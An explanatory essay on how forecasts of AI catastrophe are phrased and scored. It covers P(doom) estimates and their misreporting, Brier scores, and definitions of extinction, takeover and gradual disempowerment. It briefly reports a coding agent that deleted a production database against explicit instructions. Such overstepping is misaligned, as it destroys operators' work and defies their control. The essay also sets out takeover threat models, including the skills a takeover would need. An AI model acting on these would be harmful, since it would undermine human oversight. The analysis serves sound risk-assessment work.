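# Resolution criteria for forecasts of AI catastrophe and technological singularity

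## What a probability of AI catastrophe says, and what it leaves out

Resolution criteria are written rules that specify which observations would settle a forecasting question as yes or no, by what date, and on whose judgement. Forecasters routinely write them for elections and inflation figures. Forecasts that artificial intelligence will kill or overpower humanity usually lack them, as do forecasts of a technological singularity, a supposed period in which machine intelligence drives change so fast that earlier trends no longer guide prediction. The public mostly gets a bare percentage, which people in the field call P(doom).

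The name "p(doom)" comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. People in the AI industry shared such estimates before the press took an interest. By December 2023, the New York Times was writing of a "morbid new statistic" sweeping Silicon Valley, according to the journalist Amanda Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). "Doom" has no agreed definition. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

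### The estimates of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on getting AI systems to do what people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) printed the two posts one after the other.

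The two posts use different deadlines. Coxon's is the end of the decade, meaning the end of 2029 or 2030 depending on how one counts, and Coxon attached no probability to it. Hubinger attached a probability only to the later deadline, ten years from September 2026, although Hubinger's opening words, "Jacob is correct here", could be read as agreement with everything Coxon had written, including the date.

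Within two weeks several writers had combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. VandeHei and Allen themselves opened by saying that the researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". The headline of Welch (2026), *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, presented current staff as agreeing with Coxon's whole sentence. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, credited Coxon with a percentage that Coxon never gave, though the article below the headline quotes Hubinger correctly. Shendruk also quotes Hubinger correctly, but a few lines later writes of a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a column in The Irish Times on 21 September, asked whether a pension was still worth paying into. Tom's Hardware kept the ten years in its headline, *More than 10%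 chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The other writers probably confused the two forecasts because both posts contain the word "decade".

Changing the date changes the forecast considerably. If the risk ran at a steady rate, a 10% chance over ten years would amount to a little over 4% by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% over the full ten years. On that assumption, the misreported version implies roughly twice the risk Hubinger described. But Hubinger may not think the risk is steady, and the post doesn't make clear how it is spread over the ten years. More of the 10% would fall before 2030 if Hubinger expects the danger to peak in the next few years, and less if Hubinger expects it later.

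People who repeat Hubinger's estimate have also tended to drop the "more than." Someone could honestly have written that post whether they put the probability at 11% or 60%.

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a higher figure. At a summit in India on 23 October, Turner put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. Turner described this as an intuitive judgement from experience in AI safety, not the output of a formal model. Five weeks earlier, Turner had also written "roughly one in three" in the Guardian, but that figure was for an AI takeover, meaning that AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes, and it had no time limit. If AI deliberately kills everyone, it has presumably taken over, so takeover must be at least as likely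 as extinction by that route. The two chances can be equal only if nearly every takeover would kill everyone within the ten years. Turner may believe this, but it is at least as likely that "one in three" is a general level of alarm that Turner attaches to whichever outcome is under discussion.

Nikola Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. On 26 November, Jurkovic published an open letter to family members. Its central sentence, quoted in Faisal's *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (2026), puts the probability that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030" at about that of a coin toss, "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development". This is more careful than most such statements because it includes a date and a condition. Faisal's headline turns "destroyed or disempowered"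 into a question of survival, though a disempowered humanity might well be alive. Deccan Chronicle's headline, *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), omits the condition about a slowdown.

That omission matters because a conditional probability can differ from the overall probability. For example, a reader might accept Jurkovic's 50% if there is no slowdown, put the risk at 10% if there is one, and think the two cases equally likely. That reader's overall probability is half of 50% plus half of 10%, or 30%.

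Later writers have stretched the words of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, further than anyone else's. Shendruk defines P(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and then lists Amodei at 10–25%. Scribner reports the same range as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome". At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go really, really badly at 25%. That covers extinction, but also many outcomes in which most people survive. His probability of extinction can therefore be no higher than 25% and could be far lower, so listing 25% under "extinction" treats an upper bound as an estimate.

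Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in TIME in October that there is roughly a 50% chance that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, kills all humans. As *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the essay, Irving does not claim the figure is precise, but argues that a system would need only skill at hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts and coordinating with other agents, and that companies already train for abilities very close to these. The summary gives no date by which this would happen. It also leaves unclear whether the 50% applies to the world as it stands or only to a world in which somebody has built a superintelligence. A reader who doubts that anyone will build one soon would infer a much lower risk from the second reading.

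| Speaker | Number | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | "the next decade" | none | no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
| Turner, October 2026 | one in three | AI kills humanity | ten years | only that it "depends on what we do next" | intuition; large training runs are hard to foresee |
| Irving, October 2026 | roughly 50% | superintelligent AI kills all humans | none reported | unclear | four skills that would suffice |
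| Jurkovic, November 2026 | about 50% | humanity destroyed or disempowered | end of 2030 | no substantial deliberate slowdown | loss of control; AI-aided bioweapons; leaders ceding decisions to machines |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | things go very badly | none | none | none with the number |

The reasons in the last column explain why a speaker is worried, but not why the speaker's probability is 10% or 50% rather than some other number.

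### Degrees of belief, and how to score them

All of these are subjective probabilities, numbers between 0 and 1 that express how strongly someone expects an event, given what they know. They need not come from counting past cases. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball at random from an urn that holds ten red balls and ninety white ones. People who give such figures often admit that they are subjective. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, recently gave a figure of 10–20%, and told CNN that anybody who produces such a number is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports.

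Some critics conclude that nobody should publish these probabilities. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when an alignment researcher gives a percentage, the public assumes there is both expertise and evidence behind it, although nobody has ever observed an extinction of this kind. Gold still accepts that subjective probabilities are useful for comparing beliefs and updating them as news comes in.

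Subjective probabilities can rest on hunches, and the usual way to judge them is to look at many forecasts by the same person. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability happens. Calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record, so a single forecast cannot be calibrated. Hubinger gave survival a probability of up to 90%, so he will not be refuted if humanity is alive and well in September 2036.

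Calibration is also not enough. Someone who forecasts rain every day at the local average will be calibrated and of little help to anyone choosing a day for a picnic. Forecasters therefore prefer a measure that also rewards telling cases apart. The commonest is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For N yes-or-no questions it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

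where pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten events and one of them happens. The nine that failed to happen cost 0.01 each, the one that happened costs 0.81, and the average is 0.09. A person who said 50% every time would score 0.25. A better-informed rival who gave 80% to the event that happened and 2% to each of the others would score about 0.004.

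The score also rewards honesty, which matters for public statements about AI. Someone who believes the probability is 10% can expect a score of 0.09 by reporting 10%, but a worse score of 0.10 by reporting zero, or 0.13 by reporting 30%. Speakers on AI risk face pressure in both directions. Coxon alleges that executives soften their language in the press to sound sensible, and VandeHei and Allen report critics who say that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations. A scoring rule would penalise both understatement and exaggeration on any question that somebody can eventually score. Human extinction is an awkward case, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

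### The clairvoyant test

No one can score a forecast unless its question has an answer. Decision analysts check this with a thought experiment from Ronald Howard of Stanford, in which a clairvoyant knows every fact about the future but not what the forecaster meant. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it yes or no without asking for clarification.

Hubinger's statement comes closer to passing than most, because "all humans" is about as clear as an outcome can be. But the clairvoyant would still have to ask whether AI killed everyone if a terrorist group designed the virus that did it with a chatbot's help, and whether "the next decade" means the ten years after the post or the 2030s. Several reports, including the one in Tom's Hardware, also describe a more than 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone. Read strictly, that is the probability that AI becomes able to do it,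 which might be much higher than the probability that it does.

Jurkovic's coin-toss forecast has a clear date but an unclear outcome. A clairvoyant who saw all of 2030 in perfect detail might see governments that still hold elections but leave most real decisions to machines, and would still be unable to say whether humanity was "disempowered", because the word's meaning is unclear. The forecast's condition about a "substantial" slowdown is unclear in the same way. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and a clairvoyant could not tell from Jurkovic's sentence alone how much more than that would count as "substantial".

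Amodei's version fails outright, because a clairvoyant could not look up whether things had gone "really, really badly." The phrase may be a sensible way to convey a level of concern on a stage, but it cannot be right or wrong in the way that a forecast can.

### What such forecasts are for

The economist Tim Harford asks in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) what anyone hopes to achieve by predicting AI catastrophe. He judges such forecasts by a standard from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that many expert forecasters were too vague to hold to account. Tetlock's remedy was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that waiting is not a fully satisfactory way to test a prediction that all humans will die.

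Harford argues that many predictions are not sincere attempts to see the future. Some are small talk. Others win attention, and Harford thinks AI companies have drawn a great deal of it away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Others build a reputation, as Roger Babson's did. Babson, one of the first economic forecasters, had little success applying Newton's physics to the economy, but prospered by advertising the forecasts that happened to come true. Even a sincere and accurate forecast may not help. Harford retells the strategist Kees van der Heijden's story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully projected world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. The projection might have been perfect, but the company needed to know whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles, and the planners had not asked.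 Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of P(doom) estimates is a good way into the serious conversations about AI.

This complaint seems right about bare percentages. It is much weaker against a statement that specifies its outcome, date and conditions, because such a statement can serve purposes that a bare percentage cannot.

The most obvious use of these probabilities is to compare them. Hubinger and Turner named the same outcome and nearly the same period, and their figures, one in three and more than 10%, are compatible. Jurkovic's 50% is harder to compare with the forecasts of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems do the forecasting. Harford reports that those systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The gap between Jurkovic's figure and the 2030 forecast looks hundredfold. Some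 of it may be a real difference of opinion about AI, but we can't tell how much, because the forecasts answer different questions. A loss of human control that killed nobody would count for Jurkovic but not for the project, and only Jurkovic assumes that nobody slows down.

A definite claim also gives an opponent something to dispute. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher, said in September that there was now "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% can both agree with that phrase, and they would discover their disagreement only when one of them proposed an expensive response.

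Clear resolution criteria also make it easier to hold forecasters accountable. VandeHei and Allen thought the September warnings important enough to put before Congress, but also called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Readers can at least partly appraise Jurkovic's forecast of a 5–20% chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027 because AI has taken over or has badly disrupted daily life. Most readers will be able to check the outcome by January 2028. That one result will be weak evidence about Jurkovic's judgement, since even a 20% chance means that people will probably celebrate as usual. Readers could learn quite a lot from a few dozen forecasts of that kind, which would also make it hard to advertise only the successes, as Babson did.

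A forecast needs to be most specific when people use it to make decisions. Whether to pay into a pension depends heavily on the date, so the columnist's question in The Irish Times changes if the deadline is 2036. For a government, the condition attached to a forecast matters more. Jurkovic and Turner both want the leading companies to slow down. To judge whether a slowdown is justified, a government would need two probabilities of catastrophe, one with the slowdown and one without it. Jurkovic's coin toss gives the second. If slowing down would cut the risk from 50% to 5%, almost any sacrifice would be justified. If it would cut the risk only to 48%, the same effort might do more good elsewhere. Which estimate is closer could well depend on whether the danger is everyone's death or a gradual loss of control.

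## Defining the bad outcome: extinction, takeover, disempowerment and lost potential

People who talk about AI "doom" usually have one or more of five outcomes in mind. Extinction is the death of every human. In mass death, a large share of humanity dies but some people survive. An AI takeover puts AI systems in power against human wishes, but need not kill anyone. In gradual disempowerment, humans slowly lose the ability to steer their own future, perhaps without any AI system trying to take it from them. The broadest outcome is existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

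These outcomes overlap, but they are distinct. A takeover could leave most people alive and richer than before. A human dictator who used AI to make a cruel regime permanent would ruin most of the future, even though no AI system had taken over. The differences also affect how to respond to the risk. *taboo p doom*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes two people with the same P(doom), one who expects AI to strip humans for their atoms and another who expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone may live well. Measures that would prevent the first outcome might do nothing to prevent the second.

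### Lost potential

The broadest outcome is existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition, which in his 2013 version is either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), shortened this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", since extinction also destroys that potential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent.

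Both give a surprising answer in one case. Suppose AI systems take everything beyond the solar system and leave the solar system to humans, who live there freely and comfortably but can never expand. On the usual reading of Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe, because billions of galaxies are within reach and humans would have kept only a minute share of what they might have had. Yet many people would call it a good result. Paul Christiano, commenting on King's (2024) essay *Stop talking about p(doom)*, thought that a plain reading of "existential risk" would probably not include humanity being confined to the solar system. Someone who shares that intuition could consistently put P(doom) at 20% and the probability of existential catastrophe, in Bostrom's sense, above 90%.

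Ordinary English supports Christiano, since an existential threat to a country is a threat to destroy it, not to limit its growth. It also seems strange to put the loss of galaxies that nobody has visited in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive. The reply is that humans are the only known species with a prospect of settling those galaxies, and that a loss can be enormous even if people never got used to having what they lost. This is a dispute about values, so two people could agree on every fact about an outcome and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

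Bostrom's wording adds a complication, because AI systems built on Earth may themselves be intelligent life that began on Earth. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, other beings could replace humans without it being a catastrophe, so long as they have the intelligence and capacity for feeling that made humans matter. Even replacement by an AI that felt nothing might not be a catastrophe, if it went on to create great numbers of beings with good lives. The test case therefore depends partly on what the AI systems do with the other galaxies. The potential of Earth's intelligent life may be preserved if they fill those galaxies with flourishing minds, but not if they turn them into something without value, such as paperclips.

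### Judging the loss before or after the event

Greaves starts from the observation that extinction is too narrow a definition. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level for ever, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to keep permanent control of the world. She therefore counts any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. (Some philosophers deny that extinction would be very bad, and they would need another benchmark.)

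That leaves the question of when to measure the badness. One option is to judge in hindsight, so that an event was an existential catastrophe if it caused the loss of most of the value of humanity's future. But nobody could apply that label with confidence when it mattered, because a dictatorship that looked permanent might fall after twenty years. The definition could also include acts that it would be odd to call existential catastrophes, such as helping a stranger across the road. Doing so slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of those children may become the permanent tyrant of the world.

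The other option is to use expected value, the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is the value of the future and p is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports. The terms p_C and p_X are those probabilities adjusted on the supposition that C happens and that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly, respectively. The fraction α is large; Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

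If a dictatorship used AI to make itself permanent and the public found out only years later, the expected value of the future would fall sharply for anyone who simply updated on the discovery. But the catastrophe would have happened when the regime took over. Greaves avoids counting the discovery as a second catastrophe by considering what it would cause rather than what it would reveal. Philosophers call this way of adjusting probabilities counterfactual imaging.

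Greaves concludes that what Bostrom and Ord call "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value. She considers a dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out but has a 1% chance of falling. If "potential" meant the best future that remains possible, which is the obvious reading, humanity would have lost none, because the best future is still possible. But if a free future is worth 100 units, the dictatorship 2 and extinction 0, and people had been sure of the free future, the takeover cuts the expected value from 100 to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2, or 2.98. That 97% loss is enough on either choice of α. Ord also considers defining potential as the expected value if humanity follows the best possible policy, but Greaves objects that many of the scenarios people fear are disasters precisely because humanity will not follow it. She prefers to speak of a "permanent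 loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". The word "permanent" excludes even a vast horror if it ends within decades and leaves later centuries as they would have been.

This definition suits philosophers better than forecasters, because applying it requires a judgment about what is valuable. For example, confinement to the solar system would forfeit nearly all potential value if value grows in proportion to the resources people control, but little if a few billion good lives are almost as valuable as trillions.

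Under this definition, whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how strongly people expected it. Greaves notes that an event that was nearly certain beforehand hardly lowers expected value. Suppose a good future is worth 100, a takeover with survivors 20 and extinction 0. For someone who gave takeover a 10% chance and a good future 90%, the expected value beforehand was 92, and the takeover destroys 78% of it. For someone who gave takeover 95% and a good future 5%, the expected value was only 24, and the takeover destroys 17% of it. With α at 50%, the takeover is an existential catastrophe by the first person's estimates but not by the second's. A question writer would have to fix a common baseline, such as the value of the future if nobody had built advanced AI.

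### What disempowerment requires

Another Oxford philosopher, Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain great power, and asks whether humans would then lose theirs. They might not, because power in the sense of being able to do things can grow for everyone at once, unlike power over other people, which requires someone to be subject to it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and the patients gain too.

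Bales separates three ways in which humans could be disempowered. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans. The power has to be illegitimate because a good basketball coach has a lot of power over the team without disempowering anyone. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter, friendships and worthwhile things to do. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

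Each of these needs more than powerful AI. An AI system has a reason to control people only if their labour is useful to it or their interference could harm it. It must therefore be strong enough to overpower humans but not so strong that they are useless and harmless to it, a range that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Even inside that range, force has to work better than trade. An AI system that could use human labour might pay for it instead, as countries often find trade cheaper than conquest.

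AI systems can incapacitate and disenfranchise people without aiming to control them, if they seek nearly all resources. How much they seek depends on the scope of their goals. A trading system that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs very little, while one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are vastly more capable than humans and have such open-ended goals, but regards the existing arguments for those assumptions as speculative.

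Bales also considers a case similar to the solar-system one. Humans keep most of Earth's resources, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. These humans can still build good lives, so they are not incapacitated, but they are disenfranchised because they have no say in most of what happens. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment, because people will be more willing to use the word if they think the outcome is bad.

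Some of these conditions are much easier to observe than others. Statisticians could count deaths and track incapacitation through hunger, housing and reported well-being. Investigators could establish who holds office, who owns what, and whether humans can still reverse a decision that an AI system has made. They could not determine from data alone whether a given power is legitimate, or how small humanity's remaining influence must be before it counts as lost. People alive at the time also could not observe that any of these conditions was permanent.

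### A collapse lasting a million years

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, faced these difficulties in 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, and needed one outcome that all of them could forecast. Rosenberg later explained the choice of outcome to critics on the Effective Altruism Forum (*All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*).

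The team first wanted to stay close to Ord's definition. After interviews with a few experts and several rounds of discussion, they had no satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and they found the destruction of humanity's long-term potential even harder to define. Their advisers from the worried side thought that extinction and "unrecoverable collapse" would cover enough of the danger, so the team dropped dystopia and kept those two. A collapse was unrecoverable if it began before 2100 and then, for at least a million continuous years, either world output stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the human population stayed below one million.

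This question passes the clairvoyant test, unlike one about lost "potential". But no human judge could settle it, because nobody would know whether a collapse qualified until a million years had passed. The thresholds are also very low. A billion people living on $1,000 a year each would produce $1 trillion, so a ruined world would need fewer people or lower incomes than that to qualify by output. A world of half a billion subsistence farmers would count, provided that their descendants never recovered. The permanent totalitarian regime on Greaves's list would not count, because a government that ruled eight billion miserable people could easily keep output above the threshold.

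Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the definition captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes to be expected from AI takeover. Greenblatt saw no reason for the economy to collapse in most takeovers, because machines would make it grow enormously, and thought that whoever was in charge would probably keep some humans alive. AI systems might kill billions of people and leave the survivors a billionth of all resources, which could still support a very large population. They might instead gain influence over a powerful country through an alliance and never reach a point where killing people was useful. Or they might win legal rights, respect ordinary property, and earn their way to owning almost everything. Greenblatt accepted that people could disagree about how bad the peaceful takeovers were.

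If Greenblatt's estimate of a quarter is right, a forecaster who answers 5% under the institute's definition may expect a 20% chance of existential catastrophe through takeover. The advisers evidently expected most takeovers to end in extinction or collapse, so the definition fit their expectations better than Greenblatt's.

Greenblatt suggested asking instead whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. Rosenberg found this helpful and proposed defining AI control of resources and power. Greenblatt then added a second condition, that either nobody intended these systems to be humanity's successors, or somebody did but the systems turned out to be so badly misaligned that the people who appointed them would in hindsight have preferred to appoint better-aligned systems or keep control themselves. Greenblatt thought it unfortunate that the wording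 had to be so complex.

The second condition is needed. Rosenberg conceded that the institute's own takeover question, about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, would count a world in which people freely chose to follow good AI advisers. The question was also ambiguous if humans merged with machines. Greenblatt's fix describes the feared outcome much better than a trillion-dollar threshold does, but it would be much harder to judge because it relies on the hindsight of people who may be dead by then, or whom the AI systems may have persuaded that everything is going well.

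### Outcomes with no moment of onset

A violent takeover would have an approximate date. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose the same influence gradually, with no such date. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed humans as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. That need weakens as AI systems take over those roles. Losses in one area can then speed up losses in another, for example when firms that employ almost nobody use their wealth to influence the law. No AI system has to plot anything, and each step may be voluntary and profitable, but the process could still end with humans permanently unable to change course.

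"Loss of control", the phrase that many governments prefer, has a similar problem. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, written by experts from many countries, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". One coding agent recently wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, which arguably meets the European definition but clearly does not meet the international one. A forecaster could therefore put the probability of loss of control by 2030 at 100% under the European definition and 2%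 under the international one.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. They rank events by severity (how many people are harmed and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. A forecaster can give a probability for each degree without deciding where loss of control begins.

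Stix and colleagues' way of placing events on the scale is less convincing. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in the 130 works they reviewed, but only 12 were specific enough to graph. They used the same estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence. A scenario's position on one axis therefore fixes its position on the other, so the graph cannot show a mild harm that never ends. Gradual disempowerment might look like that for decades, but they left it out because of its uncertain nature. Economic cost is also a poor measure of Greenblatt's takeovers, in which the economy booms. They report finding no numerical definition of existential catastrophe in the literature, although Rosenberg and colleagues had already used one.

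### One set of beliefs, three probabilities

Suppose a forecaster divides the possible outcomes for this century into the mutually exclusive categories below, and thinks each of the first five would permanently lose most of the future's value.

| Outcome by 2100 | Probability | Extinction? | AI takeover? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power and kill everyone | 3% | yes | yes | yes |
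| AI systems seize power and kill billions, but leave survivors | 5% | no | yes | yes |
| AI systems seize power without mass killing and leave humans the solar system | 7% | no | yes | yes |
| Humans hand over decisions by degrees and can never take them back | 12% | no | no | yes |
| A human dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent | 8% | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 65% | no | no | no |
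| **Total for each definition** | | **3%** | **15%** | **35%** |

This forecaster can truthfully give a P(doom) of 3%, 15% or 35%. The million-year definition would give about 3%, unless the survivors in the second row were very few or very poor. If the forecaster decided that life in the solar system was an acceptable result, the 35% would fall to 28% without any change in their predictions. The 3% and 15% would stay the same, because extinction and takeover do not depend on how much anyone values distant galaxies.

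### Whether to drop the term P(doom)

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argues that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should stop using the term P(doom). Among other things, it can mean the probability that AI kills us within ten years, that it kills us within two centuries, or that we die soon after somebody builds a superintelligence. Two people may argue about their percentages when they actually disagree about whether current methods can produce a superintelligence. King also considers the term bad rhetoric. Most people find explicit probabilities odd, and when they hear an odd claim in an odd format, they tend to dismiss both. The term has also come to mark people as members of a group, which makes it easy to dismiss everyone who uses it as a "doomer". King would name a precise event when talking to people who are used to probabilities, and would talk to everyone else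 in ordinary language about gambling with an unproven technology.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to King, gave an example of how the ambiguity can hide what people disagree about. Alice says her P(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob says his is 5%, meaning extinction, but he also thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it in exchange for having AI. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks humans will probably stay in charge. They nearly agree on how likely disempowerment is, but disagree about whether it matters.

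Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could cause extinction, dislikes the term "p(doom)" for other reasons, which are reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He argues that a useful probability would depend on what people do about the danger, and that people with the same number may have entirely different pictures of how AI works. The figures are also rough, and he suspects that forcing an intuition into a number can damage the intuition. He adds that most people lack the calibration training they would need to give a meaningful number, and that in practice the number works like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would be both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

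Several respondents pointed out problems with that question. It doesn't specify whose policy is meant, and a treaty between governments is very different from a rule inside one company. "Prevent" might mean cutting the risk to 10% or to zero. One respondent compared it to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France within fifty years. The policy people choose also depends on their overall view of how AI will develop, so two people could name the same treaty for incompatible reasons, just as they can give the same P(doom).

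Other replies defended the numbers. One respondent thought that P(AI takeover) was perfectly reasonable to ask about, and that people working to prevent takeover need rough estimates of it under different assumptions to choose what to work on. *In partial defence of p(doom)* defends the original term more modestly, as a way to start a conversation. Its author, whose own figure is about 80%, would explain the basic arguments to an AI company employee who answered "less than 1%", but would talk to one who answered "80%" about what people in that job ought to do. The author concedes that people mean different things by P(doom) and sees little reason to spread the term further.

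King's complaint about ambiguity is a good reason to stop using the word "doom", but not to stop giving probabilities. Alice and Bob would have quickly found their real disagreement if each had given separate probabilities for extinction and takeover. Yudkowsky's first objection would still apply to both probabilities, because each should change with what governments and companies do.

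## Writing the question: threshold, deadline, cause and conditions

A forecasting question about an outcome such as extinction or takeover has to specify how much harm counts, by what date, what part AI must have played, and what the forecaster should assume about the rest of the world. Three large projects asked about AI disasters in 2025 and 2026 and defined these terms differently. Their forecasts range from well under 1% to more than 60%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the questions.

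### How much harm counts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing group that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a panel of 339 experts, whom the institute compares with superforecasters and the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

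The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth survey wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. The forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

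Another question set a much higher death threshold. It required an AI catastrophe to coincide with the deaths, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The experts' median forecast was 2% by 2050, compared with 62% when the threshold was 50 deaths instead of about 800 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models do the forecasting. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO takes the four highest-scoring models on a general index of AI ability, with at most one from each model family, and reports the median of their forecasts. The project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), adds that the models make new forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale. On 10 September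 2026, the median forecast was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2050. Individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

The launch post compares these forecasts with Amodei's 25%, which it misreports as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a much broader definition in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24 that included fraud, cyberattacks, unemployment and AI systems pursuing their own goals. For each risk, they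 divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030.

"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a non-material harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The most likely were dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and the centralisation of power (18.0%). Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

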